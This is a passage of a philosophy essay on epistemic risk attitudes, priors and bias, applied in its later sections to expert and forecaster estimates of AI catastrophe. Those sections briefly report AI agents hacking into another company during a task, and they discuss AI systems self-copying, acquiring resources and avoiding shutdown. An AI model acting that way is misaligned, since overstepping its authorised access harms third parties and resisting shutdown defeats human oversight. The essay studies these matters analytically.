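Even if fear of practical losses should stay out of credences, other values may still affect them. Isaac Levi, who opposed Rudner, said scientists should rely on shared "canons of inference" and ignore the wider consequences of their work. As Douglas recounts in *Values in Science*, these canons included simplicity, scope and explanatory power, and Thomas Kuhn called them values in 1977. Kuhn thought scientists could share these values and still disagree, because they might interpret or weigh them differently. Others have doubted that the list is neutral. Helen Longino proposed alternatives such as novelty, which she defended partly by arguing that established theories often contained sexist assumptions.

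We can't set credences without facing these questions, because the data don't settle how much simplicity should count. Jeffrey noted the problem in a footnote. Carnap's theory seemed to escape Rudner's objection because it made the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis a matter of logic. But one first had to choose the function that determined those degrees, and Carnap called that choice a practical decision. Choosing such a function is much the same as choosing a prior.

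The separation view is compatible with both uniqueness and permissivism, because it only bars practical values from influencing credences. It doesn't rule out choosing a prior near 0.5 out of a strong dislike of being confidently wrong. Ruling that out requires an argument about priors, because the arguments about decisions don't apply to it.

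## How to tell a risk attitude from a bias

A juror accused of prejudice against the defendant could reply that she is bold in her opinions, and that bold people can rationally have priors far from 0.5. Four tests can help tell whether her prior comes from an epistemic risk attitude or from a bias. An epistemic risk attitude is an attitude to being wrong in general, so it should affect her opinions on many questions, not only the one in dispute. It should not depend on which answer she would like to be true. It should affect her prior but not how she reads new evidence, and it should not change when someone offers her a reward for a particular opinion. None of these tests is conclusive, but someone who fails several can't plausibly explain her prior by her attitude to risk.

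### Which answer the person would welcome

A risk attitude must not depend on which answer is welcome. This follows from Permutation Indifference, the condition in Pettigrew's theory that rearranging an option's values among the possibilities makes it no better or worse. Suppose the juror's prior in guilt is 0.9. A prior of 0.1 would give her the same two penalties with the verdicts swapped, so the two priors are equally good for her, however she weights the best and worst cases. If she insists that 0.9 is right for her and 0.1 is wrong, something other than her attitude to risk must explain it, such as an opinion about defendants or a fear of letting a murderer go free.

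One way to apply this test is to keep the evidence the same and change which answer the person would welcome. Clifford's shipowner was sure that his own ship was sound. If he had known just as much about a competitor's equally old and patched ship, general boldness about old ships would have made him equally sure of that one. If he would have doubted the competitor's ship, his confidence in his own came from wanting it to be sound.

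Someone who rejects Permutation Indifference, as Schwarz does, can still use this test. Under Babic's tornado rule, an attitude to error can favour one side, since the least risky credence is 0.42 rather than 0.5. That credence depends on how the forecaster compares the two mistakes, so a storm enthusiast who longs to see a tornado and a neighbour who dreads one would share it if they compared the mistakes in the same way.

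Permutation Indifference, however, allows a juror to choose her prior out of hope or fear. If a bold juror may start at either 0.9 or 0.1, she could choose 0.1 because she wants the man to be innocent, or 0.9 because she fears having a murderer at large. Pettigrew's theory gives no grounds for criticising either prior.

The loophole is larger for bolder people. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. If the best-case weight w is above one half, the two permitted priors are w and 1 − w, and the odds of the higher prior are (w/(1 − w))² times those of the lower one. This ratio is 2.25 for a weight of 0.6, 9 for 0.75 and 81 for 0.9. A cautious person has only one permitted prior, so there is no choice for hope or fear to influence.

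James might have welcomed the loophole, since he let the passions decide what the intellect leaves open. But a hopeful person will probably favour the welcome answer on one question after another. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in each of ten things she hopes are true. If she treats them as unrelated, she must give five or more disappointments a probability of only about 0.0016. If her hopes have no bearing on the truth, she should expect about five. If that many do occur, and she had given some credence to her hopes being a poor guide, she should lower her other hopeful credences too. So hope can select a rational prior, but its influence will last only on questions whose answers rarely become known.

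### How long a prior lasts

Bayes's rule is easier to follow in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose two people have priors of 0.02 and 0.30 in some claim, and both learn evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, meaning it is five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person's odds rise from 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020, to about 0.102, a credence of about 0.09. The second person's odds rise from 0.30/0.70, or about 0.429, to about 2.14, a credence of about 0.68. The second person's odds were 21 times the first person's before the evidence and still are, because both were multiplied by 5. More shared evidence won't change that factor of 21 if both people assign the evidence the same likelihood ratio.

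The gap between the credences does change. If both people learn several independent things of the same strength, their credences are:

| Pieces of evidence | Starting from 0.02 | Starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

The first piece of evidence widens the gap between the two credences from 0.28 to 0.59, and the gap doesn't fall below 0.02 until the fifth. So two people who both reason perfectly may disagree more after learning something than before. If the evidence is instead five times likelier when the claim is false, the gap narrows at once, because the credences fall to about 0.004 and 0.08.

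Shared evidence closes such a gap when it keeps supporting the same answer, the people agree on how strongly it does so, and neither of them started at exactly 0 or 1. Evenly balanced evidence doesn't close it, so five pieces in favour and five equally strong pieces against would leave these two people at 0.02 and 0.30 again. The gap can also last when a question is about a single future event and little evidence is available until it happens.

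### Reading new evidence

In Pettigrew's theory, an attitude to risk affects only the prior. It can therefore explain why one person's odds are 21 times another's, but not why someone habitually discounts unwelcome evidence. If someone with a prior of 0.02 sees evidence that is five times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and rises only to 0.03, he has treated the evidence as about one and a half times more likely. Caution about his prior doesn't justify that.

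The damage is worse when the discount is one-sided. Suppose a woman with a prior of 0.30 counts welcome evidence at its full strength of 5 but treats equally strong unwelcome evidence as if its strength were 2. One welcome and one unwelcome piece should cancel out and leave her at 0.30, but they raise her credence to 0.52, and four such pairs raise it to 0.94.

It can be hard to tell whether two people read evidence differently because one is biased. Suppose a matching fingerprint has a probability of 0.9 if the defendant acted alone, 0.3 if he had an accomplice, and 0.3 if he is innocent. One juror thinks a guilty defendant would have acted alone with a probability of 0.75. For her, the match has a probability of 0.75 if he is guilty, which is 2.5 times its probability if he is innocent. For another juror, who gives acting alone a probability of only 0.25, the figures are 0.45 and 1.5. Neither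 has misread the fingerprint. They differ on how strongly it supports guilt because they have different priors about how the crime would have happened. The test works properly only if one asks about possibilities specific enough for both jurors to agree on the probability of a match.

Psychologists face a similar difficulty when they study optimism. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan reported in 2011 that people learn more from good news than from bad. They asked volunteers to estimate their own chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, told them the average rate for each, and then asked for new estimates. The volunteers moved their estimates further towards the average when it was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

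Punit Shah and colleagues replied in 2016 that this method can make an unbiased person look optimistic. Suppose a woman who has never smoked thinks that the average person has a 10% chance of getting some lung disease and that her own chance is 5%. Then she learns that the average is 8%. This is higher than her estimate for herself, so the experimenters would count it as bad news and expect her to raise her estimate. But it is lower than she thought the average was, so she should lower her own estimate to about 4%. Neil Garrett and Sharot defended the original finding in 2017 with further tests. In 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, which optimism can't explain, so it is doubtful how much of the original effect was optimism. If people do learn less from unwelcome news, that is a bias, since an attitude to epistemic risk would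 treat welcome and unwelcome news alike.

### Rewards and track records

A reward for holding a particular opinion, such as a bribe to believe that the moon is hollow, should not change anyone's credence. A reward for accuracy is different because it may lead people to look for more evidence. Rewards can also change what people report without changing what they think, which makes bold or timid forecasts hard to interpret.

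Suppose a forecaster and her rival both have a credence of 0.7 that an event will happen, and the more accurate forecast wins a prize. The rival reports 0.7. If she also reports 0.7, they tie. If she reports 0.75, which is bolder than her credence, she wins whenever the event happens, so she has a 0.7 chance of winning outright.

Caution about money has the opposite effect. Suppose someone receives a payment that falls as her Brier penalty rises, and that she follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². With a credence of 0.9, she does best to report 0.9², or 0.81. With a credence of 0.7, she does best to report 0.5, which makes her payment the same either way. An experimenter who took her reports at face value would conclude that she had very cautious opinions, when she only wanted a safer payment.

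Forecasting tournaments give people little reason to favour one answer and produce long records that anyone can check. Don Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 on a three-year tournament in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of political events. On average, the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, and by about one point after training and teamwork. So at least some of the overconfidence was a mistake that people could learn to correct. But these figures are averages, so they don't show whether some forecasters were overconfident year after year.

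Underconfidence also has causes other than temperament. Jonathan Baron and colleagues explained in 2014 why the average of many people's forecasts tends to be too close to 0.5. If each forecaster has a different part of the evidence, each may rightly be only moderately confident, even though the combined evidence would justify much more confidence. Their average forecast is then too cautious, even if each individual forecast is reasonable.

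A forecaster's record also limits what she can excuse as boldness. Like the juror who learned how often people with her background had been right, she should be less confident in her next forecast if her confident ones have often failed, whatever her attitude to risk when she chose her prior.

### Whether people have a general attitude to risk

A person who is bold about only one question may still have a single attitude to epistemic risk. Suppose the juror considers both the defendant's guilt and the authorship of the anonymous poem, and weights the four combinations of answers, from best case to worst, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. One permitted prior gives 0.45 to each of the two combinations in which the defendant is guilty. Her credence in his guilt is then 0.9, but her credence that the minor poet wrote the poem is 0.5. Another permitted prior makes her bold about the poem and neutral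 about the defendant. Boldness on one question therefore doesn't prove bias, but it is more suspicious if she is bold only on questions where she has a favourite answer.

Whether people have a general attitude to risk is a question for psychology, where most of the research concerns practical risks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. The measures included questionnaires about willingness to take risks, tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and questions about actual behaviour such as smoking and gambling. Frey and colleagues found a general factor that accounted for 61% of the variance their model explained. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on this factor correlated at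 0.85, which is high enough to suggest a lasting trait.

The general factor accounted for only about 19% of the total variance, and the whole model for 31%. The factor also hardly appeared in the behavioural tasks, and people's self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.06 with their behaviour in them.

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in the earlier study *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, emphasised differences between areas of life. They developed a questionnaire with 560 students and, a month later, retested 121 of them, chosen to span the range from cautious to bold. They classified students as risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking in financial, health, recreational, ethical and social matters. Nobody was risk-averse in all five areas, and only four people were risk-seeking in all five.

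These figures are weaker evidence against a general trait than they look. Weber and colleagues counted a student as risk-averse or risk-seeking only if her score was more than one standard deviation from the average, so few students could be at the same extreme in every area. If the areas were unrelated, then among the 116 students they classified, the expected number who were risk-seeking in all five areas would be less than 0.01, and about 19 would be neutral in all five. In fact, four were risk-seeking in all five and 41 were neutral. These results fit a general tendency combined with large differences between areas, which is also what Frey and colleagues found.

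Weber and colleagues found that the students differed more in how risky they thought the activities were than in how much they disliked risk. Once they took each student's own ratings of risk and benefit into account, 107 of the 116 were averse to the risks they perceived. Most of those who said they were likely to do risky things thought the activities were fairly safe or very rewarding. Weber and colleagues also cite research which found that entrepreneurs differed from other managers in being too optimistic about the risks, not in liking risk more. So what looks like a bold temperament may often be a low credence in danger, and one has to ask whether that credence fits the evidence.

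There are signs that it sometimes doesn't. The students tended to rate activities with greater benefits as less risky, with an average correlation of −0.46, although in real life greater benefits usually come with greater risks. We would expect this if liking an activity made it seem safer. But a good climber may enjoy climbing more than other people and also be in less danger, so the correlation doesn't prove bias. The ratings were also gut feelings on a five-point scale, not credences.

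The most extensive recent evidence makes a general risk attitude harder to identify. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. The average correlation between measures was 0.17. Questions about willingness to take risks correlated at 0.41 with one another, but the correlations between these questions, behavioural tasks and reports of actual behaviour were about 0.1 or less. The questions had a reliability of 0.61, compared with 0.25 for the tasks. The measures' unreliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed, so Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that the different kinds of measure capture the same thing.

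Psychologists do not appear to have an established measure of epistemic risk attitudes. Bagaïni and colleagues sort their 358 measures into 14 areas, including driving, smoking, investment and social life, and none of them concerns the risk of having inaccurate opinions. Weber and colleagues' questionnaire asks people how likely they would be to speak their mind about an unpopular issue, but this concerns the risk of expressing an opinion rather than the risk of being wrong. A direct measure would have to reveal how someone chooses credences when she has little evidence and cares only about accuracy. If she is paid for accuracy, her attitude to money may affect her answers, and if she isn't, researchers have only her description of herself. For practical risks, people's self-descriptions agree only weakly with their behaviour, which is a reason to distrust both as guides to epistemic risk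 attitudes.

### Williams's defence of temperament

We can ask what role temperament ought to have even without a good way to measure it. Williams's *The Role of Temperament in Philosophical Inquiry* defends James's claim that philosophers may legitimately rely on temperament. Williams defines temperaments as deep, general dispositions of a person's emotional nature that are in some sense unchosen, affect how she experiences the world and partly determine her behaviour.

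Williams considers three objections. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse argue that if philosophers disagree because of their temperaments, they have nothing left to argue about. Another objection is that a theory's truth has nothing to do with whether someone finds it satisfying, so temperament would make the results of inquiry arbitrary. Gerald Myers adds that feelings could guide us to the truth only if reality happened to match them, which he considers an outrageous assumption.

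The main reply is that a philosophy must fit the facts and the rules of logic, and must also give people a meaningful picture of the world that they can live by. Williams lets people use temperament to judge only how well a theory meets the second requirement. If two theories explain all the evidence equally well, people may choose the one that suits their temperament. But temperament is never evidence that a theory is true, and it must give way when clear evidence contradicts it. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, and it means that feelings need not match reality.

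He also thinks temperament affects the course of inquiry by making people sensitive to certain kinds of evidence and giving them the confidence to pursue a risky idea before it has much support. He responds to the worry that nobody would have anything to argue about by pointing out that philosophers can still look for inconsistencies, work out consequences and develop new theories. He adds that people who admit the influence of temperament may become less dogmatic. He accepts that if two theories fit all the evidence and each suits a different temperament, the disagreement could be permanent.

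This is a reasonable defence of letting temperament guide what we investigate and what outlook we live by, but it gives little support to temperamental priors. A prior is an estimate of how likely something is to be true, and Williams does not count temperament as evidence for truth. His case of two theories that explain the evidence equally well is also less neutral than it seems, because the theories may have different priors and therefore different probabilities. A person passes the tests above if she adopts the more satisfying theory as a guide to life and leaves her credences alone, but if she raises her credence in it because it is satisfying, she has favoured the welcome answer.

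The claim that temperament makes people notice certain evidence also creates a difficulty, because Williams accepts that people weigh evidence in light of their temperaments, and an epistemic risk attitude should not affect how they weigh it. He relies on people with different temperaments to test one another's ideas over the long run. This could plausibly correct the problem when evidence keeps accumulating, since even priors of 0.02 and 0.30 then soon lead to nearly the same credence. It works much less well when evidence is thin or mixed, and a group whose members share a temperament may not notice that they share a mistake.

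He also replies that temperaments are not arbitrary, because they are general types that many people share. That makes them relevant to what a satisfying philosophy must provide, but a common disposition can still distort people's judgment of what is true. For example, learning too little from bad news would still be a bias if most people did it.

Williams himself says that a person's theories can be criticized as too pessimistic even if she has a pessimistic temperament. She can examine how her temperament influences her in a particular case and reject that influence. The same is true of priors. A juror can explain her prior by her gloomy nature, but the other jurors can still ask whether she would be as gloomy about a defendant she liked.

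## Cautious and bold priors about AI catastrophe

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will be catastrophic for humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability, which makes it a credence, and notes that "doom" usually covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. Expert guesses collected in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) run from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have long warned about advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano are at about 50%. If temperament can ever make different priors rational, it should do so on a question like this.

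### Why the prior matters so much

There is no record of civilisations that built machines cleverer than themselves, so p(doom) cannot be estimated by counting past cases, as an insurer can count house fires. Estimates rest instead on theoretical arguments and on judgments about events that have never happened, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that there is no standard method for making them. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed not unreasonable, but he also said, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

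Shared evidence narrows a difference in priors only if people agree on what it supports, and with AI they often don't. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, some forecasters thought that extremely fast economic growth caused by AI would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign of dangerous AI to come. Suppose two people both start with a credence of 0.10 in catastrophe. If one thinks such growth is twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming and the other thinks it half as likely, the growth moves them to 0.18 and 0.05, so they now disagree because of evidence they share.

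### How a cautious person could sound alarmist

Pettigrew's Generalised Hurwicz Criterion weights outcomes by rank instead of by probability. Under this criterion, a person who is cautious about epistemic risk gives every possibility the same prior probability. If she considers only whether AI will cause a catastrophe or not, her prior for catastrophe is 0.5. If she distinguishes between a catastrophe, a great improvement in human life and no great change, she gives each of them 1/3. Most people would call her an alarmist if she announced a 50% chance of catastrophe, although she chose that number to avoid being badly wrong in either direction.

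A bold person with a best-case weight of 0.96 over two outcomes can rationally start with a very low probability of catastrophe, 0.04, or a very high one, 0.96. If we treated the published estimates as priors, LeCun and Yampolskiy would both be epistemically bold, and Hinton and Christiano would be cautious. In everyday speech, "cautious" is closer to "worried", and by that standard Yampolskiy is the most cautious of the four and LeCun the least. These estimates are not priors, however, since all four men have considered a great deal of evidence and would give reasons for their numbers.

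A cautious prior also depends on how one divides up the question. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their forecasters disagreed mainly about four things: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. A cautious person might think that a catastrophe requires all four to go badly, and that each can go only well or badly. If she treats the 16 combinations as equally likely, she gives the worst one a probability of 1/16.

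| How a cautious person divides the question | Prior in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Extinction, disempowerment, neither | 2/3 |
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 1/2 |
| Catastrophe, great improvement, no great change | 1/3 |
| Four conditions, each going well or badly | 1/16 |

Equally cautious people could start anywhere from about 6% to 67%, depending only on how they divide up the possible futures, so it is hard to call any particular number the cautious one. A person can reply that some of these divisions are more natural than others, or that she knows enough about the world to reject an even spread, but either way she is relying on something other than her attitude to risk.

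Under Babic's tornado rule, someone who would rather raise a false alarm about AI than miss a catastrophe should set her prior at 0.42 if she wants to minimize epistemic risk.

### Four types of caution and boldness

Suppose going ahead with a powerful AI system is worth 1 if all goes well and −19 if it causes a catastrophe, and waiting is worth 0. These numbers are only illustrative, since most people would count human extinction as far worse. A risk-neutral person goes ahead if her credence in catastrophe is below 5%. Under Buchak's risk-weighted rule, a practically cautious person might use r(p) = p², which lowers the limit to about 2.5%, and a practically bold person might use r(p) = √p, which raises it to about 9.8%.

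| Epistemic risk attitude | Practical risk attitude | Prior in catastrophe | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0.5 | Waits, until evidence about 39 times as likely if AI is safe |
| Cautious | Bold | 0.5 | Waits, until evidence about 9 times as likely if AI is safe |
| Bold | Cautious | 0.04 or 0.96 | Waits at either prior |
| Bold | Bold | 0.04 or 0.96 | Goes ahead at 0.04, waits at 0.96 |

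Only a person who is bold in both ways, and whose boldness happens to favour safety, goes ahead without more evidence. The practically cautious person with a prior of 0.04 also waits, but little evidence would change her mind, because evidence twice as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't would lower her credence to about 0.02. So two people who both want to wait may have credences as different as 0.04 and 0.5.

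As the loss grows, both attitudes matter less. If a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as success is good, even the practically bold person waits unless her credence in catastrophe is below about 0.02%. A defender of uniqueness would accept the practical half of the table and reject the rest.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

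Perhaps they hadn't argued for long enough. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online, summarised one another's views in moderated calls and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

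The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

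The median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start of the study and about 210 times at the end. Three independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, would not quite bring the sceptic up to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how divided experts are in general. The study is more useful for showing what failed to close the gap.

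Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement, since members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether, by the end of 2030, evaluators would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. For a typical pair of opponents, one who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and one who put it at 22.9%, learning the answer would shrink the gap by only about 5% on average.

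The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

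Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed on more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that large mammals on most continents often died out after a more intelligent species arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Sceptics and the concerned both start by generalising from the past, the sceptics from slow change and the concerned from displacement. In Schwarz's model of epistemic risk, a bold person trusts patterns more than a cautious one does. Boldness would therefore make each group more confident in its own pattern and push the two further apart. A cautious person would put less trust in either pattern and probably end up between them. Most of the disagreement comes from the groups picking different patterns, which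 the model doesn't explain.

Several sceptics found even their own low forecasts worryingly high, and another wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". These sceptics combined low credence with practical caution, like the third type in the table. On Weatherson's account of belief, such a person may be 99% confident that AI won't cause a catastrophe and still not be entitled to believe it outright, because so much is at stake.

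### Familiarity with the arguments

If one side has evidence that the other lacks, their credences can differ even if their temperaments don't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. He asked how familiar they were with certain concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, and found two clusters of belief. In one, respondents see AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and they think warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, they see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself.

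Those in the first cluster tended to know less about AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will pursue similar means, such as staying in existence. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

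Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the data also fit the reverse explanation, that people who are already worried read about the danger. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23. Field also gave each participant a short text, either a warning about technology or, as a baseline, a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the texts had any effect, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. About 10% of those he contacted replied, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

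Having people read a short text is a weak test of the suggestion. FRI's project was a stronger test, and its sceptics moved from 0.10% to 0.12% after a median of 80 hours. Unfamiliarity may explain why many machine learning researchers are unconcerned, but it can't be the whole explanation for people who have studied the arguments at length and still reject them.

### Estimates published in 2026

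The largest recent survey of AI researchers was the fourth in a series by the research group AI Impacts. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, says the 1,580 respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% in 2023, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few respondents changing their answer from 5% to 10% could have produced most of the jump in the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so half the researchers gave estimates outside that already wide range.

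About a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and it thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

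| Respondents | Date of answers | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10% |
| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| FRI's expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
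| FRI's expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |

The second row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its definition of catastrophe is much broader than extinction, so its figures aren't comparable with the researchers' 10%, though headline writers may easily confuse them.

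Estimates of existential risk from AI depend on who answers as well as on the question. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5% on average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference between this figure and AI researchers' estimates partly to self-selection. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median of 10.0% in answer to the AI Impacts question. 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because developers train them on much the same text and may train them to avoid extreme answers.

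### After the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to solve a problem. In September, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

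These statements show that prominent people were more alarmed in public, but not that estimates had risen. Hinton's 10% is lower than the 50% that *The Economics of p(doom)* lists for him, but it covers only the next decade, so he may not have changed his mind. Christiano gave no number with his warning.

The surveys don't settle the question either. AI Impacts published its results in September 2026, after the attack, but its respondents had answered in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) panel finished on 10 June. Opinions had been moving before then. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

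Two surveys came after the incidents. Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers in early October. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. In November, a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the probability at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a third group thought too little is known to give a number. None of these surveys put the same question to the same people before and after July, so there is no good measure of how far the incidents changed anyone's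 credence.

By their own estimate, FRI's median sceptic in 2023 would have gone from 0.1% to 1% on learning that evaluators had found AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. That treats the finding as about ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The concerned participant in the typical pair would have gone only from 22.9% to 30.5%, a ratio of about 1.5, because she half expected such a finding anyway. The Hugging Face attack was a different event, but if each had responded to it as they would have to that finding, a sceptic at 0.12% would rise to about 1.2% and a concerned participant at 20% to about 27%. The gap would grow from 20 to 26 percentage points while the ratio between their odds would fall from about 210 to 31, so whether the two are converging would depend on which measure one uses.

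### Testing both camps for bias

If an epistemic risk attitude lies behind someone's estimate, it should also affect their estimates on other subjects. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to every cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and biological risks, though the difference was much larger for AI. Risk attitudes could explain this general difference. By Pettigrew's standard the superforecasters were bolder, since their estimates were further from one half on every threat. But superforecasters may instead attend more to how rarely disasters happen, or people who already fear a danger may be more likely to become experts on it. These results don't distinguish between the three explanations.

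Karger and colleagues found a more suspicious pattern among the strongest believers in AI risk. These participants gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This fits the idea that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. However, a bold prior would also matter most on long-range questions, since evidence about next year is much better than evidence about 2100. The overestimates are harder to excuse, because other participants' forecasts are a matter of fact, and misjudging them in the direction of one's own opinion is a familiar bias.

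The sceptics also face difficulties. Their lowest final estimate was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Defending that as a prior requires a best-case weight of 0.999999, which is about as extreme as the weight Pettigrew found hard to defend. Someone who started at 0.5 would instead need evidence about a million times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question also said that their estimates wouldn't change at all if three of five prominent alignment researchers halved theirs. They may have had good reason to distrust those researchers, but it is odd that their opponents' change of mind would have no effect on their estimates.

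Another test is whether people believe what they would like to be true. Nobody wants extinction, but a person who has given her career to AI safety may not want to hear that it was unnecessary, and a person who builds AI for a living has a reason to hope that it is safe. On Field's five-point scale, agreement that warnings of catastrophe are overstated averaged 3.57 among people in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. We would expect this pattern if people's jobs shaped their beliefs, but also if their beliefs shaped their choice of job. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers.

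Some evidence suggests that FRI's sceptics were not merely optimistic about AI, and that its concerned participants were willing to take good news into account. The sceptics were not less worried about everything AI might do. Their median estimate of the chance that people will use AI in ways that cause a large drop in human well-being by 2100 was 4%, against 2% for the concerned group. In 2026 the median superforecaster on FRI's panel gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts. Among the eleven concerned participants in 2023, six lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave the growing attention of governments and the public as their reason.

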